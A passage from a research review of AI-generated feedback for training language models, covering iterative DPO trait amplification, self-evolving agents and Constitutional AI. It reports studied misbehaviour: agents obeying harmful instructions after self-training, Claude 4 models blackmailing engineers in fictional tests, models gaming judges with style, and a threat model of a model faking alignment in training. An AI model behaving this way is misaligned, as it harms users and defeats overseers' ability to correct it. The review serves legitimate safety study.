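- the penalty parameter is small enough for the number of comparisons.

Additional rounds can reduce the bound by at most half, so the claim that repeated self-rewarding overcomes a poor start is weaker than it sounds. The claim rests on the term containing κ, which shrinks with every round. Since c also covers the starting model, κ is at most 1/c, and that term is at most 1/√c.

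The bound also gives little information about long responses. If the most likely response has 300 tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 2 in 100 trillion. Using the bound to rule anything out would take tens of trillions of comparisons, whereas Yuan and colleagues used a few thousand per round.

Fu and colleagues describe the process as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. The safeguard does not cover a model whose preferred response is harmful, because they analyse only indecision and state that the early rounds don't aim to match an outside standard.

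A model that usually responds harmfully may still have a refusal as its single most likely response. Suppose it gives one stock refusal 10 per cent of the time and 90 different harmful responses 1 per cent of the time each. With β at 1, the log-probability reward squares and rescales these probabilities in every round, so the refusal rises to 53 per cent and then to 99 per cent. A stock harmful response among 90 different refusals would come to dominate just as quickly. The same advantage for uniform wording probably explains why harmful responses became rarer in most of Khattar and colleagues' experiments with voting.

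### Measured safety after self-training

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured safety before and after several kinds of self-training. They call harmful changes in agents "misevolution". An agent here is a system that uses a language model to carry out tasks and learns from its own experience.

Shao and colleagues tested models trained with Absolute-Zero, in which a model sets itself programming problems and solves them, and with AgentGen, which generates environments and planning tasks for an agent. After training, every model gave a smaller share of safe responses to harmful requests or refused fewer of them on their tests. They also repeated Absolute-Zero training on two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models for 200 steps, testing them every 10 steps. The share of safe responses tended to fall throughout, so the decline was gradual rather than the result of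 one bad update.

A third system, SEAgent, learns to operate a computer by practising tasks chosen based on its recent failures. Before this training, the agent refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites. Afterwards, in the examples Shao and colleagues describe, it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites.

Harmful behaviour did increase after self-training, but these results don't directly test self-generated preferences. In Absolute-Zero, for instance, a program checks the model's solutions by running the code, so the rewards can be accurate about programming but unrelated to harm. Most likely, training for other skills weakened the models' tendency to refuse harmful requests, as ordinary instruction tuning can also do. *SEABench* (2026) criticises the misevolution study for not establishing that self-evolution, rather than chance or some other factor, caused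 the failures. Comparing these models with others trained for equally long on tasks written by people would help to separate these explanations.

Shao and colleagues also found that an agent became less safe even though its weights did not change. They had a programming agent based on Qwen3-Coder, a 480-billion-parameter model, solve software problems for three rounds and summarise the strategies that had worked. With these summaries in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4 per cent of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4 per cent, and its attack success rate rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. In the remaining quarter of cases, it neither refused nor succeeded.

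In another test, seven leading models received records of past actions and the feedback on them, in 40 invented cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Several of the models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the actions with the best past ratings in more than 60 per cent of cases, even though these actions now worked against the user or the business. In one medical case, where the user had been shot, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

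## Does a planted trait grow over repeated rounds?

Shao and colleagues found that models became less safe after self-training, but did not control which tendencies the models started with or which responses the training favoured. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) controlled both in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They planted a known trait in a model, trained a chain of models, each on the outputs of the one before, and measured the trait after every round. In most runs the trait held steady or faded. The exception was DPO on pairs that always favoured the latest model's responses. Traits then grew reliably if each round continued from the latest model, but mostly did not if each round started again from the original.

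### Planting a trait and scoring it

Three of the seven traits are directly relevant to safety: sycophancy, misanthropy and misalignment. The others were hopelessness, superstitious optimism ("lucky"), a mystical, gushing tone ("bliss") and pessimism about NVIDIA shares. Roe and colleagues planted each trait by training a model on a small set of machine-written examples. The misalignment examples contained risky financial advice, such as putting an entire work bonus into one technology start-up.

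After each round, the model answered 12 questions that gave the trait a chance to appear. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored each response from 1 to 100 for the trait and again for coherence. Roe and colleagues counted a run as amplification if the trait score was at least 15 points above that of the newly seeded model in any round from the fourth onwards, even if it later fell. They chose 15 points to stay above the noise in the scoring.

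### Learning by imitation

Two of the three settings involve no preferences. In supervised fine-tuning, a chat model answers everyday questions about work, health and personal decisions, and the next model learns to imitate the answers. In synthetic document training, the model continues neutral openings such as "Teenager wins national science competition", and the next model learns from these documents. This is a small-scale version of AI-written web pages entering later models' training data. In both settings, each round normally starts from a fresh copy of the original model, so the trait can pass to the next model only through the text.

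Planted traits rarely grew, and growth depended on small details. In one set of supervised runs, the lucky trait grew when Roe and colleagues planted it with 24 examples, but when they used 26, it faded almost to nothing by the sixth round. More data did not produce more growth. With 250 or 1,000 responses per round, the bliss trait stayed roughly constant, and in some runs it lasted for 20 rounds without growing.

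The planted trait grew in 12 of 270 runs with synthetic documents. The trait was bliss in five of these runs, pessimism about NVIDIA in five and misalignment in two. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, bliss and misalignment grew with 30 documents per round but held steady or faded with 50. Some of these cases persisted when the learning rate or batch size changed, but most did not.

Roe and colleagues also repeated supervised runs in which the trait had grown. When they kept the model with the planted trait and changed only the randomness in later rounds, the trait grew in 43 of 170 repeats, and in 36 of those 43 the trait was hopelessness. When they also planted the trait afresh, it grew in only one of 170.

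The second figure may understate how reliably traits grow. The researchers had looked for the smallest number of examples that would plant each trait, and for hopelessness, only about four examples separated a barely planted trait from a strongly planted one. With a new random seed, the model often didn't acquire the trait, so there was nothing to amplify. The first figure better measures whether a trait grows once a model has it.

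### Pairs that always favour the latest model

The DPO experiments used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 chat model. In the first round, Roe and colleagues built 100 pairs, each with an example of the trait as the winner and the original model's response to the same prompt as the loser. In each later round, they built 40 to 160 pairs, with winners from the latest model and losers from the original model, and trained on each pair once.

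The label depends only on which model wrote each response, so the labels favour a harmful trait when the latest model shows it more often than the original does. Roe and colleagues intend this labelling rule as a simplified version of users who consistently prefer a newer model. The experiment shows how such labels affect a policy, but it does not estimate how often a real judge would produce them.

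The formulas from the earlier calculation explain why the starting point matters. Given two responses A and B from such a pair, the odds that A came from the latest model are

[latest(A) / original(A)] ÷ [latest(B) / original(B)]

where latest(A) is the probability that the latest model gives to A. The Bradley–Terry score that fits the labels is therefore the logarithm of latest(y)/original(y). The reference model in these experiments was always the model that the round started from, so the ideal policies are

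continuing: next(y) is proportional to latest(y) × [latest(y)/original(y)]^(1/β)

restarting: next(y) is proportional to original(y) × [latest(y)/original(y)]^(1/β)

When β is 1, restarting from the original model reproduces the latest model exactly, because training rebuilds the difference between the two. Continuing from the latest model adds that difference again.

Suppose the original model shows a trait in 5 per cent of its responses and planting raises this to 20 per cent. When only one response in a pair has the trait, that response wins 83 per cent of the time. Restarting keeps the share at 20 per cent in every round, while continuing raises it to 54 per cent and then 96 per cent. The labels also become more one-sided as the trait spreads, because the two models differ more. When the share reaches 54 per cent, the response with the trait wins 96 per cent of these pairs.

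The results mostly follow this pattern.

| Training | Each round starts from | What happened to the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on chat responses | Original model | Usually held or faded |
| Synthetic documents | Original model | Grew in 12 of 270 runs |
| Synthetic documents | Latest model | No clear growth |
| DPO | Latest model | Strong growth for luck and bliss, moderate for misanthropy, very small for misalignment |
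| DPO | Original model | Mostly no growth |

Continuing from the latest model was not enough by itself, since doing so with documents produced no clear growth in the trait. According to a LessWrong summary of *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, supervised training that continued in the same way did not reproduce the DPO result either. DPO's preference pairs push the next model beyond its predecessor, whereas imitation gives it a fixed target to copy.

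In another version of the lucky experiment, Roe and colleagues took the losing responses from the model two generations back instead of from the original model, and the trait still grew reliably. The models that produced the winning and losing responses may have differed only slightly, but each round pushed the policy further in the direction it had just moved.

### The harmful traits grew least

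Luck and bliss, which are odd but mostly harmless, grew the most. Misanthropy grew moderately with little loss of coherence. Misalignment hardly grew, although Roe and colleagues think it might grow with more data or more extreme settings.

One possible reason is that planting had little effect on the responses scored for misalignment. The planted examples concerned risky investments, while the test questions were about topics such as energy drinks, a neighbour's parking and a broken heater. Pairs of this kind can only strengthen an existing difference. If planting had raised the share of misaligned responses from 5 to 6 per cent, the misaligned response would win only 55 per cent of the pairs in which exactly one response was misaligned, and the first few rounds would change little.

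The LessWrong summary lists sycophancy among the traits that grew under DPO, but the paper's DPO experiments cover only luck, bliss, misalignment and misanthropy. The paper names sycophancy as a trait that user feedback might plausibly amplify. The evidence that the traits most relevant to safety grow under DPO therefore comes mainly from misanthropy in one small model.

### When a real model supplies the labels

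*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) studies format bias, a preference for certain styles of presentation regardless of content. An actual reward model labelled responses from Llama 3 8B, either all at once or over several rounds in which the updated policy wrote the new responses. Repeated rounds of DPO amplified the bias much more than a single round did. After the first of the repeated rounds, on 20,000 pairs, the model was already about as biased as one trained on 60,000 pairs at once. The bias grew even though the labels were not rigged to favour the latest model. However, a preference for lists is very different from harmful behaviour, and the policy did not judge its own responses.

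*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) describes a method that does use the model's own preferences, and it comes close to the rigged pairs. A model that has already had one round of DPO labels its new responses with the reward implied by that training. By Rafailov and colleagues' formula, this reward is highest for responses that the trained model makes much more likely than its reference model did. The score that fits Roe and colleagues' pairs depends on the same kind of likelihood ratio. If the earlier training had made a harmful trait more common, the implied reward would tend to favour it. The method also uses the latest model as the reference in each round, the same arrangement in which planted traits grew.

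### Traits the original model already has

The original model lacks the planted trait, so starting again from that model tends to weaken the trait. Van Niekerk and colleagues warned about harmful behaviour that a model already has, which the same restart may strengthen.

In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) analyse a chain of learners that all start with the same beliefs. Each learner uses Bayes' rule to update those beliefs on examples from its predecessor, picks the most probable explanation and writes examples for the next learner. They prove that after enough generations, the learners settle on an explanation that the shared starting beliefs favour over similar alternatives. The bias that grows is the one in the starting beliefs, which each new learner reintroduces.

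This may also explain why the amount of data mattered so much for planted traits. Suppose the original model favours ordinary advice over superstitious advice by 9 to 1. If the predecessor's examples triple the odds of the superstitious style, the ordinary style still leads by 3 to 1, and the next learner passes on ordinary advice. If a larger set raises those odds a hundredfold, the next learner adopts the superstitious style and passes it on. Whether a few dozen examples transmit the trait can depend on chance, but several hundred usually do.

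Under the theorem, an outside filter can remove unwanted explanations before they reach the next learner. Without a filter, a chain that keeps returning to a harmful original model would likely become more consistently harmful. The proof assumes that each learner chooses its most probable explanation, which may not happen in real training. Ren and colleagues still expect the general trend to hold, and suggest that repeated DPO may carry a more serious risk of amplifying a malicious bias.

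An earlier experiment with GPT-2, a small, old OpenAI model, fits this account. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 on 1,518 American political news articles, split equally between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The trained model then wrote the same number of articles, the next model learned from those, and so on for ten generations. A separate classifier labelled each article's political leaning.

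Before any of this training, 46.8 per cent of GPT-2's articles leaned right, whereas a balanced model would have produced about a third. The share rose to 53.7 per cent after training on the balanced real articles and peaked at 67.6 per cent in the sixth generation of synthetic training. No labels or preferences favoured right-leaning text. GPT-2 already had the bias that grew, which may partly explain why the result differs from most of the imitation runs with planted traits.

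The way GPT-2 wrote its articles may also have contributed. Wang and colleagues used deterministic generation, which always gives the same output for the same prompt. Taori and Hashimoto showed, for labels, that a model that always picks the most likely option can turn the most common option into the only one. Roe and colleagues sampled their responses at random, which preserves more of the less common options.

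### Does incoherence stop the growth?

Roe and colleagues call the trade-off between amplification and coherence a "natural deterrent". When a trait grew by imitation, the text usually got worse. The luckiest model ended up writing little except emojis, a hopeless one repeated its apologies, and a misaligned one produced short, repetitive insults. A developer would be unlikely to release a model in that state because it would be useless.

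But training kept strengthening the trait as the text became less coherent. The lucky score reached roughly its maximum while the text degenerated into emojis. Incoherence can therefore help prevent harm only if it appears before the trait does damage and somebody notices it and stops training.

The warning was much weaker under DPO. Coherence scores mostly stayed high as the trait grew, though the average sentence was much shorter by the fourth round. The number of plausible next tokens at each step rose along with the trait, so the model was not just repeating one template. That number fell sharply in only three of the lucky runs, which also lost much of their coherence. These runs combined weak penalties for drifting with 120 or 160 pairs per round. Roe and colleagues accept that DPO partly escapes the trade-off and call it the most concerning of their settings.

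The sycophancy results count against the claim even without DPO. In the supervised runs where sycophancy grew, the model fell into formulaic praise, but its responses still read fluently. It encouraged users who planned to stop taking their medication, replace surgery with essential oils or max out their credit cards. A user might well find such responses coherent, and some users would like them.

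The GPT-2 study offers more direct evidence that adding real data does not always stop a trait from growing. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment with a model first trained only on centrist articles, and mixed 10 per cent of the real articles back into every round. The text kept its quality, but the centrist share still rose from 72.9 to 88.2 per cent. In the experiment with balanced articles, the same mixture had preserved quality and reduced the right-leaning share to 41.9 per cent by the tenth generation. As in Ferbach and colleagues' theory, the effect of adding real data depends on what that data contains.

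This second experiment changed the study's conclusion. In the first version of *Bias Amplification*, Wang and colleagues reported that mixing in real or earlier data effectively controlled both bias and the loss of quality. In the version published in 2025, they concluded instead that bias can keep growing after the loss of quality has been controlled.

The 2025 version also argues that the changes in bias and text quality involve different parts of the network. Across 66 trained versions of GPT-2, changes in 3,243 of 9,216 neurons were significantly correlated with changes in bias, and 1,033 with changes in text quality. The two groups shared 389 neurons, close to the 364 expected by chance. This is consistent with two largely unrelated processes, though correlations alone cannot show what causes either.

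A more recent result also suggests that bias can grow before quality visibly falls. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) tested how accurately models identified people's occupations from short biographies and measured the gap in accuracy between the sexes. The gap stayed between about 11 and 13 when models trained repeatedly on human-written text, but reached 14 to 20 with synthetic text. It generally widened before scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell significantly. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) argues that passing 50,000 passages to each generation slows the growth of bias but does not stop it. Both papers study imitation and traits that arise in ordinary training, so they do not contradict the DPO results, but they limit how far the finding of no growth generalises.

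These cases support the trade-off for extreme traits that a model learns from a few dozen examples, but they give little reason to rely on it for moderate traits that leave the text fluent.

### Restarting from a fixed model, and its cost

The safeguard most directly supported by the DPO experiments is restarting each round from the original model. The lucky trait grew when each round continued from the latest model, but mostly held steady with restarts. Misanthropy did not grow significantly with restarts either.

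Even so, the formula suggests that restarting does not guarantee safety. Roe and colleagues used values of β between 0.025 and 0.4. With β at 0.4, the ideal policy in the example above would show the trait in 72 per cent of responses after one restarted round, up from 20 per cent. Their models probably stayed well below this because they were trained on so few pairs, each only once. The one restarted set-up that showed amplification combined a large set of pairs with a learning rate that did not decrease during training. The score stopped rising after the second round, but a developer who trains for longer could see more growth than most of these experiments showed.

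The main drawback of restarting is that it discards useful changes along with harmful ones. The LessWrong summary calls the defence "likely unrealistic" because it would prevent developers from making cumulative improvements. Some gains can pass to the next model through its predecessor's responses, but each new model has to learn them again. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* explains why developers want to continue training. Repeated DPO on a fixed set of pairs gives a worse policy, while new responses from the updated policy allow further improvement.

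Roe and colleagues suggest two less drastic options. One is to limit the number of consecutive DPO rounds. The other, which they have not tested, is supervised training on a fixed, carefully chosen dataset between rounds, which might hold a trait back. The GPT-2 experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that such a dataset would need to be free of the trait, since mixing in real centrist articles did not stop the centrist leaning from growing.

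Another option would be to keep the latest model's weights but penalise it for drifting from the original model. The published runs can't show whether this works, because restarting changed both the starting weights and the reference model. If training reaches the optimal policy, only the reference matters, and a trait should hold steady with β at 1 even when the weights carry over. The starting weights also matter if training stops early, so the trait could still build up over rounds. Repeating the lucky and misanthropy experiments with the latest weights and the original reference would show how much of the protection remains when a developer doesn't restart from the original weights.

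## Constitutional AI: written principles in place of harm labels

Restarting from a fixed model limits how far a harmful trait can build up over repeated rounds, but it does not change which responses the labels favour. Constitutional AI does change the labels. A model still compares the responses, but it uses a written principle to choose the less harmful one. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method, developed at Anthropic, and the term RLAIF. Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human harm labels. The method still depends on the judging model's ability to recognise harm.

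### Rewriting harmful drafts

The same group's earlier assistant, trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, often answered sensitive questions with a stock refusal. Crowdworkers had rewarded these evasive replies because they did no harm. The researchers now wanted a model that would refuse to help with harmful plans but explain why.

Constitutional AI starts with a model trained on helpfulness labels alone, which typically gives harmful responses to provocative prompts. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. A program then adds an instruction to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in the response, and the model writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy. A second instruction asks for a rewrite without the harmful content, and the new response advises against hacking. The program repeats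 this cycle four times per prompt, each time choosing at random from 16 pairs of instructions.

Bai and colleagues did this for 182,831 prompts. People wrote 42,496 of them, and a language model generated the rest. The researchers then trained a fresh pre-trained model to imitate the revisions, along with the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests.

The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. In one example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery shop, and the first revision advises against theft and suggests food banks. The second critique calls this response perfect, but the fourth says that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children. The fourth revision still suggests food banks but no longer says that stealing is illegal. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the first drafts, and the largest models did almost as well without writing a critique.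 Reward models trained on human labels scored each successive revision higher for harmlessness and lower for helpfulness.

This stage also makes the later comparisons more informative, because a model trained on the revisions can write full, harmless responses, not just short refusals.

### Comparing responses under a principle

In the second stage, the newly trained model writes two responses to each harmful prompt, and a separate feedback model compares them. The feedback model's prompt contains the conversation, the two responses marked A and B, and one principle from a second set of 16. One of these principles is to choose the less harmful response, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". A program takes the probabilities that the feedback model gives to "A" and "B" and scales them to add up to 1.

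This produced one harmlessness comparison for each of the 182,831 prompts. Bai and colleagues combined these with 135,296 human-labelled helpfulness comparisons and trained one reward model on both sets. They then ran reinforcement learning as in RLHF.

No one labelled responses as harmful or harmless for this training, but people did provide the helpfulness labels and write the principles, many of the prompts and the worked examples that showed the feedback model how to compare responses. Crowdworkers also judged the finished models.

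The feedback model was separate from the policy and stayed the same throughout, so the experiment provides little evidence about a loop in which both models change together. The feedback model was usually a pre-trained model, but one version used the helpful-only model because it was better at reasoning in writing before giving a verdict. That model could identify the less harmful of two responses well enough for its choices to be used in training, even though it readily complied with harmful requests.

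Bai and colleagues tested this ability on 438 pairs of responses, having chosen the better response in each pair themselves. Written reasoning made the larger models considerably more accurate, and nearly as accurate as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

### Recording doubt in the labels

A preference label usually records only which response won, but Bai and colleagues recorded the feedback model's probability that each response was better. If the feedback model gave A a probability of 0.7, the reward model learned to predict that A would win 70 per cent of the time. These soft labels worked much better than hard labels of 0 or 1. The researchers suspected this was because language models' probabilities on multiple-choice questions are fairly well calibrated. They compared the labels with their own answers on the test pairs and described the labels as "reasonably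 well-calibrated", but they show this only in a plot and give no expected calibration error (ECE).

Written reasoning improved the choice between responses but made the probabilities too extreme. The reasoning usually led to a clear choice, so the probability that followed was close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on such labels gave more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues therefore raised every probability below 40 per cent to 40 and lowered every one above 60 per cent to 60. A range of 20 to 80 per cent had helped slightly, and the narrower range helped more.

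The earlier odds formula shows how much this limit weakens a wrong label. A label that gives the harmful response 99 per cent implies odds of 99 to 1 in its favour, while 60 per cent implies 1.5 to 1. If every mixed pair has this wrong label, 20 per cent of responses are harmful at the start, and β is 1, training without the limit raises the harmful share to 96 per cent. Training with the limit still raises it, but only to 27 per cent.

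Most judges make mistakes on only some pairs. The next table uses β = 0.1 and assumes that the reward model learns the average of the recorded probabilities.

| Probability that the labels give the harmful response | Harmful share afterwards, no limit | Harmful share afterwards, 40–60% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 99% on every pair | Almost 100% | 94% |
| 99% on 55% of pairs, 1% on the rest | 64% | 27% |
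| 99% on 20% of pairs, 1% on the rest | Almost 0% | 2% |
| 99% on 20% of pairs, 45% on the rest | 72% | 10% |

The limit changes the direction of training only in the last row, where a few wrong labels with high confidence outweigh many correct labels with low confidence. It lowers the confidence of the wrong labels from 99 to 60 per cent and leaves the correct labels unchanged. In the other rows every label is extreme, so the limit weakens right and wrong labels equally and training still follows the majority.

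Labels that follow written reasoning are nearly all extreme, so the limit on how extreme labels could be in Constitutional AI probably served mainly to reduce how far the model drifted during training. When extreme labels are split almost evenly, the limit has about the same effect as making the penalty for drifting five times stronger. Bai and colleagues had reason to want less drift, because they kept the training settings of their earlier work, in which that penalty was very weak.

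Using many principles also protects against a single principle that misleads the judge. Some of the 16 are mainly about manner. Under one, the judge must choose the most thoughtful, respectful and cordial answer, so it might prefer courteous instructions for doing something dangerous to a blunt refusal. Suppose one principle always leads the judge to favour the harmful response, and the other 15 do so in 30 per cent of mixed pairs. If a principle is drawn at random for each comparison, the judge will favour the harmful response in only 34 per cent of mixed pairs overall. Bai and colleagues found that combining principles gave more robust reward scores than using a single one. But the same model interprets all 16, so if it doesn't recognise a kind of harm, it will miss that harm under every principle.

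### Less harm, and signs of overtraining

Crowdworkers compared the finished models by talking with two at a time and choosing the better reply at each turn. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. The models trained with AI harm labels were more harmless than those trained on the revisions alone or with human harm labels. They were also less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. Having the judge write out its reasoning made the policy slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

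The crowdworkers' instructions account for some of Constitutional AI's advantage over human labels. If two replies were equally harmless, workers had to prefer the one that engaged with the question. The human harm labels predated this rule, so the older models learned to be evasive from them and then lost comparisons for it. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this effect.

The paper also measured harm without comparing models directly, using a language model trained on people's harm ratings to score 256 responses to each of 64 prompts from 0 to 4. Harm fell steadily during training with AI harm labels. It also fell with human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, but rose with human helpfulness labels alone. On this measure, whether the labels covered harmlessness mattered more than whether a person or a model supplied them.

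When trained for too long, some models became overly harsh, and some added the same comforting phrases to most of their replies to provocative prompts. Asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model firmly rejected the idea, then told the user "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." Such phrases had presumably earned a high reward even though they had little to do with preventing harm. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage preachy or accusatory responses, which seemed to help. They could do this only because they had read the responses and noticed the problem.

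### When the judge rewards style over correctness

A judge may be able to assess harm but not other qualities. In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT to rank responses for training a 13-billion-parameter model. To reduce known biases, ChatGPT reasoned before scoring and scored every pair in both orders. People then checked samples of 500 pairs for each main type of task.

ChatGPT's labels were right 78 per cent of the time on open questions, but 56 per cent on maths and 48 per cent on multiple-choice questions. On those last two types, it tended to favour the more detailed and attractive response over the correct one.

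To see the effect on the trained model, about 20 evaluators read responses to 240 new prompts without knowing which model had written them. They marked each response as satisfactory or not and compared it with the starting model's response. In the table, a preference of 50 per cent means no difference.

| Model | Satisfactory responses | Preference over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 62.9% | 50.0% |
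| Basic AI labels, middle of training | 58.3% | 58.1% |
| Basic AI labels, late in training | 54.6% | 54.4% |
| HRLAIF, middle of training | 65.0% | 56.9% |

Midway through training with basic AI labels, evaluators preferred the new responses more often, but 11 fewer of the 240 were satisfactory. Li and colleagues found that most wins came from better presentation of answers that were already acceptable. The extra detail also introduced more false statements and faulty reasoning. After 360 training steps, the average score on four standard tests of knowledge, maths and coding had fallen from 47.3 to 39.4 while the reward kept rising, so neither the reward nor the pairwise comparisons would have revealed the decline.

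HRLAIF (hybrid reinforcement learning from AI feedback) first checks the final answers to maths and multiple-choice questions against known correct answers. It ranks correct responses above wrong ones, and ChatGPT then ranks the correct ones by their reasoning. Pairs of wrong responses have no effect on training. This raised label accuracy to 80 per cent for maths and 82 per cent for multiple-choice questions, and the average test score stayed at 47.3. The number of satisfactory responses rose by only five out of 240, and the method required answer keys, which people have to write if a dataset doesn't include them.

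Useful comparisons for harmlessness were scarce because the starting model already refused many harmful prompts, and comparing two refusals gives a reward model little information about harm. Li and colleagues therefore took 14,000 prompts from a safety dataset and used GPT-4 to identify the roughly 1,000 that the model answered harmfully. They had the model rewrite each harmful response as a harmless one and used the two versions as a preference pair. When humans checked GPT-4's judgements of whether responses were harmful, about 88 per cent were correct.

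Before reinforcement learning, 1.84 per cent of the model's responses were toxic on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups. Basic AI labels reduced this to 0.61 per cent at best, and HRLAIF to 0.31 per cent. When Li and colleagues left out the 1,000 rewritten pairs, the best figure was again 0.61 per cent, so those pairs probably account for the difference. The pairs also seem to have made the model slightly less helpful. On safety prompts, human evaluators rated 90 per cent of the starting model's responses as satisfactory, compared with 95 per cent for basic labels and 100 per cent for HRLAIF. There were only 20 such prompts, so each difference of 5 percentage points is a single response.

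Training on even the basic labels made the model less toxic but also less accurate, so one judge can improve one behaviour and damage another in the same training run.

### Can a flawed judge correct a flawed model?

*Model-driven feedback could amplify alignment failures*, a LessWrong post, argues that methods of this kind could amplify a model's existing failures of alignment or capability, because they train it on its own outputs. The post acknowledges that experiments up to then had found more benefit than harm, but cites older research on image classifiers that learn from labels they generate themselves, where a naive version of the method can reinforce early mistakes and reduce accuracy.

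The post cites the inaccurate critiques in Constitutional AI as an example. They are limited evidence for amplification, because the revisions were still less harmful and large models barely needed the critiques. But they show that a plausible written explanation is not a reliable sign of a sound judgement, which matters if developers hope to supervise training by reading the judge's reasoning.

The post's more serious concern is that a model with long-term goals of its own might recognise that it is in training and behave well to avoid correction. If it also supplied the feedback, it could hide its own failures and pass its goals on to the model it was judging. Bai and colleagues accept a milder version of this worry, that reducing the need for human feedback makes it easier to deploy systems that people have not thoroughly tested and observed. The post recommends having models write critiques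 to help people, but leaving the final judgement to a person. It acknowledges that this is slower and may sometimes be less accurate.

Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Constitutional AI* (2023) addresses a related doubt about how a model could teach itself more ethics than it started with. It argues that a model can have learned far more about ethics than its behaviour reflects. For example, GPT-4 could write a good sermon against lying and still give false answers. Training on the model's ethical judgements connects that knowledge to its behaviour, much as a patient in cognitive behavioural therapy uses reasoning to correct an anxious belief.

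But Astral Codex Ten concedes that this would not work on a model that was protecting a goal. Such a model could refuse to take part, claim its response was already ethical, or revise it in a way that left the goal intact. A separate model could judge the responses, but this helps only if that model stays aligned and the two don't coordinate.

Whether self-generated labels reinforce harmful behaviour depends on where the model's flaw lies. If a model acts harmfully but can recognise harm when asked, its labels can favour responses less harmful than its own, and the helpful-only judge in Constitutional AI is direct evidence that this happens. If the model doesn't recognise a certain harm, or recognises it and misreports it, the reward model learns the flaw from the labels. The results of Bai and colleagues don't show what happens under deliberate misreporting, because nothing suggests that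 their models were doing it.

Confidence and majority votes don't use this knowledge, because neither measures whether a response is harmful. A written principle can have the model judge harm directly. *Reverse Constitutional AI* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same kind of training with reversed principles produces harmful output, so the safety comes from the text of the principles.

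### Claude's feedback in later training

Anthropic still trains its Claude models partly on feedback that Claude produces. Its current principles are in *Claude's Constitution*, which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues published in January 2026. It explains the reasons behind the behaviour Anthropic wants, whereas the previous constitution was a list of separate principles.

In its announcement, Anthropic says Claude uses its constitution to create several kinds of training data, including example conversations, responses that fit its values and rankings of possible responses. Anthropic can use all of these to train later versions. It also warns that training is imperfect and that Claude's behaviour may not match the constitution. The announcement does not give the share of rankings in the training data or describe how Anthropic checks them.

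The principles are no longer purely human work either. Askell and colleagues list "several Claude models" among the document's authors, and Anthropic says it asked both earlier versions of Claude and outside experts for input. A blind spot in those models could in theory affect both the principles and the rankings based on them, though human authors led the writing.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, gives a more detailed account. Kutasov and colleagues tried to correct a fault in the Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers or sabotaged research in fictional tests. Claude Sonnet 4 took such harmful actions in 22 per cent of cases. They generated thousands of similar scenarios and kept only the responses in which a language model judge found no such action. Training the model on those responses reduced the rate only to 15 per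 cent.

Selecting the responses by the score of Anthropic's own reward model worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues believe the reward model, like Claude at the time, was "not well calibrated" about appropriate behaviour in this setting. They seem to mean that it misjudged which behaviour was right, not just that it was overconfident. If so, softer labels would have helped little. In this example from a developer's own training research, the model and its reward model apparently shared a weakness, but the result was a smaller improvement, not amplification of harmful behaviour.

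Another dataset, made up of conversations in which Claude advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked much better. Claude wrote a first response, then checked it against the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it to fit. Models trained on the rewritten responses took harmful actions in about 1 per cent of the original tests. Without the rewriting step, the rate was 19 per cent, even though the prompt for the first responses already encouraged behaviour in line with the constitution.

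Claude Sonnet 4 wrote these conversations, which nearly eliminated the failures, even though it failed 22 per cent of the tests itself. This supports Astral Codex Ten's argument that a model's knowledge can improve its behaviour. But Kutasov and colleagues chose Sonnet 4 because the more capable Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the fault, and they knew this only because they had tested both models.

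The main experiments trained models to imitate written responses rather than learn from preference pairs, though Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning. They also found that training on scenarios close to the tests lowered the rate measured in those tests but did not reduce misaligned behaviour in a broader set of automated checks. Their tests cover a limited number of situations, and they say these methods would not stop a model from learning bad behaviour in training that rewards it.

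## Training for safety with automated labels

Anthropic's researchers found the faults in Claude by running many tests, which takes time and money. A cheaper way to train a model for safety is to have a program produce the labels. The program can build preference pairs by a rule, such as always preferring a stronger model's response, or it can use a safety classifier's score as the reward. Both approaches have made models safer, but they can also teach unintended behaviour. The pairs can teach a model to copy a style instead of avoiding harm, and the classifier's score rewards any harmful response the classifier misses.

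### Whose responses go into the pairs

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared seven ways of building preference pairs on six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They first trained each model on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples, then used DPO to train it on pairs built from 10,000 safety-related prompts.

Afterwards, each model answered 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection. GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for each kind of pair. A reward model chose the responses described as best and worst.

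| Winning response | Losing response | Average ASR | Range over six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen response from the original dataset | The model's own | 57% | 31–69% |
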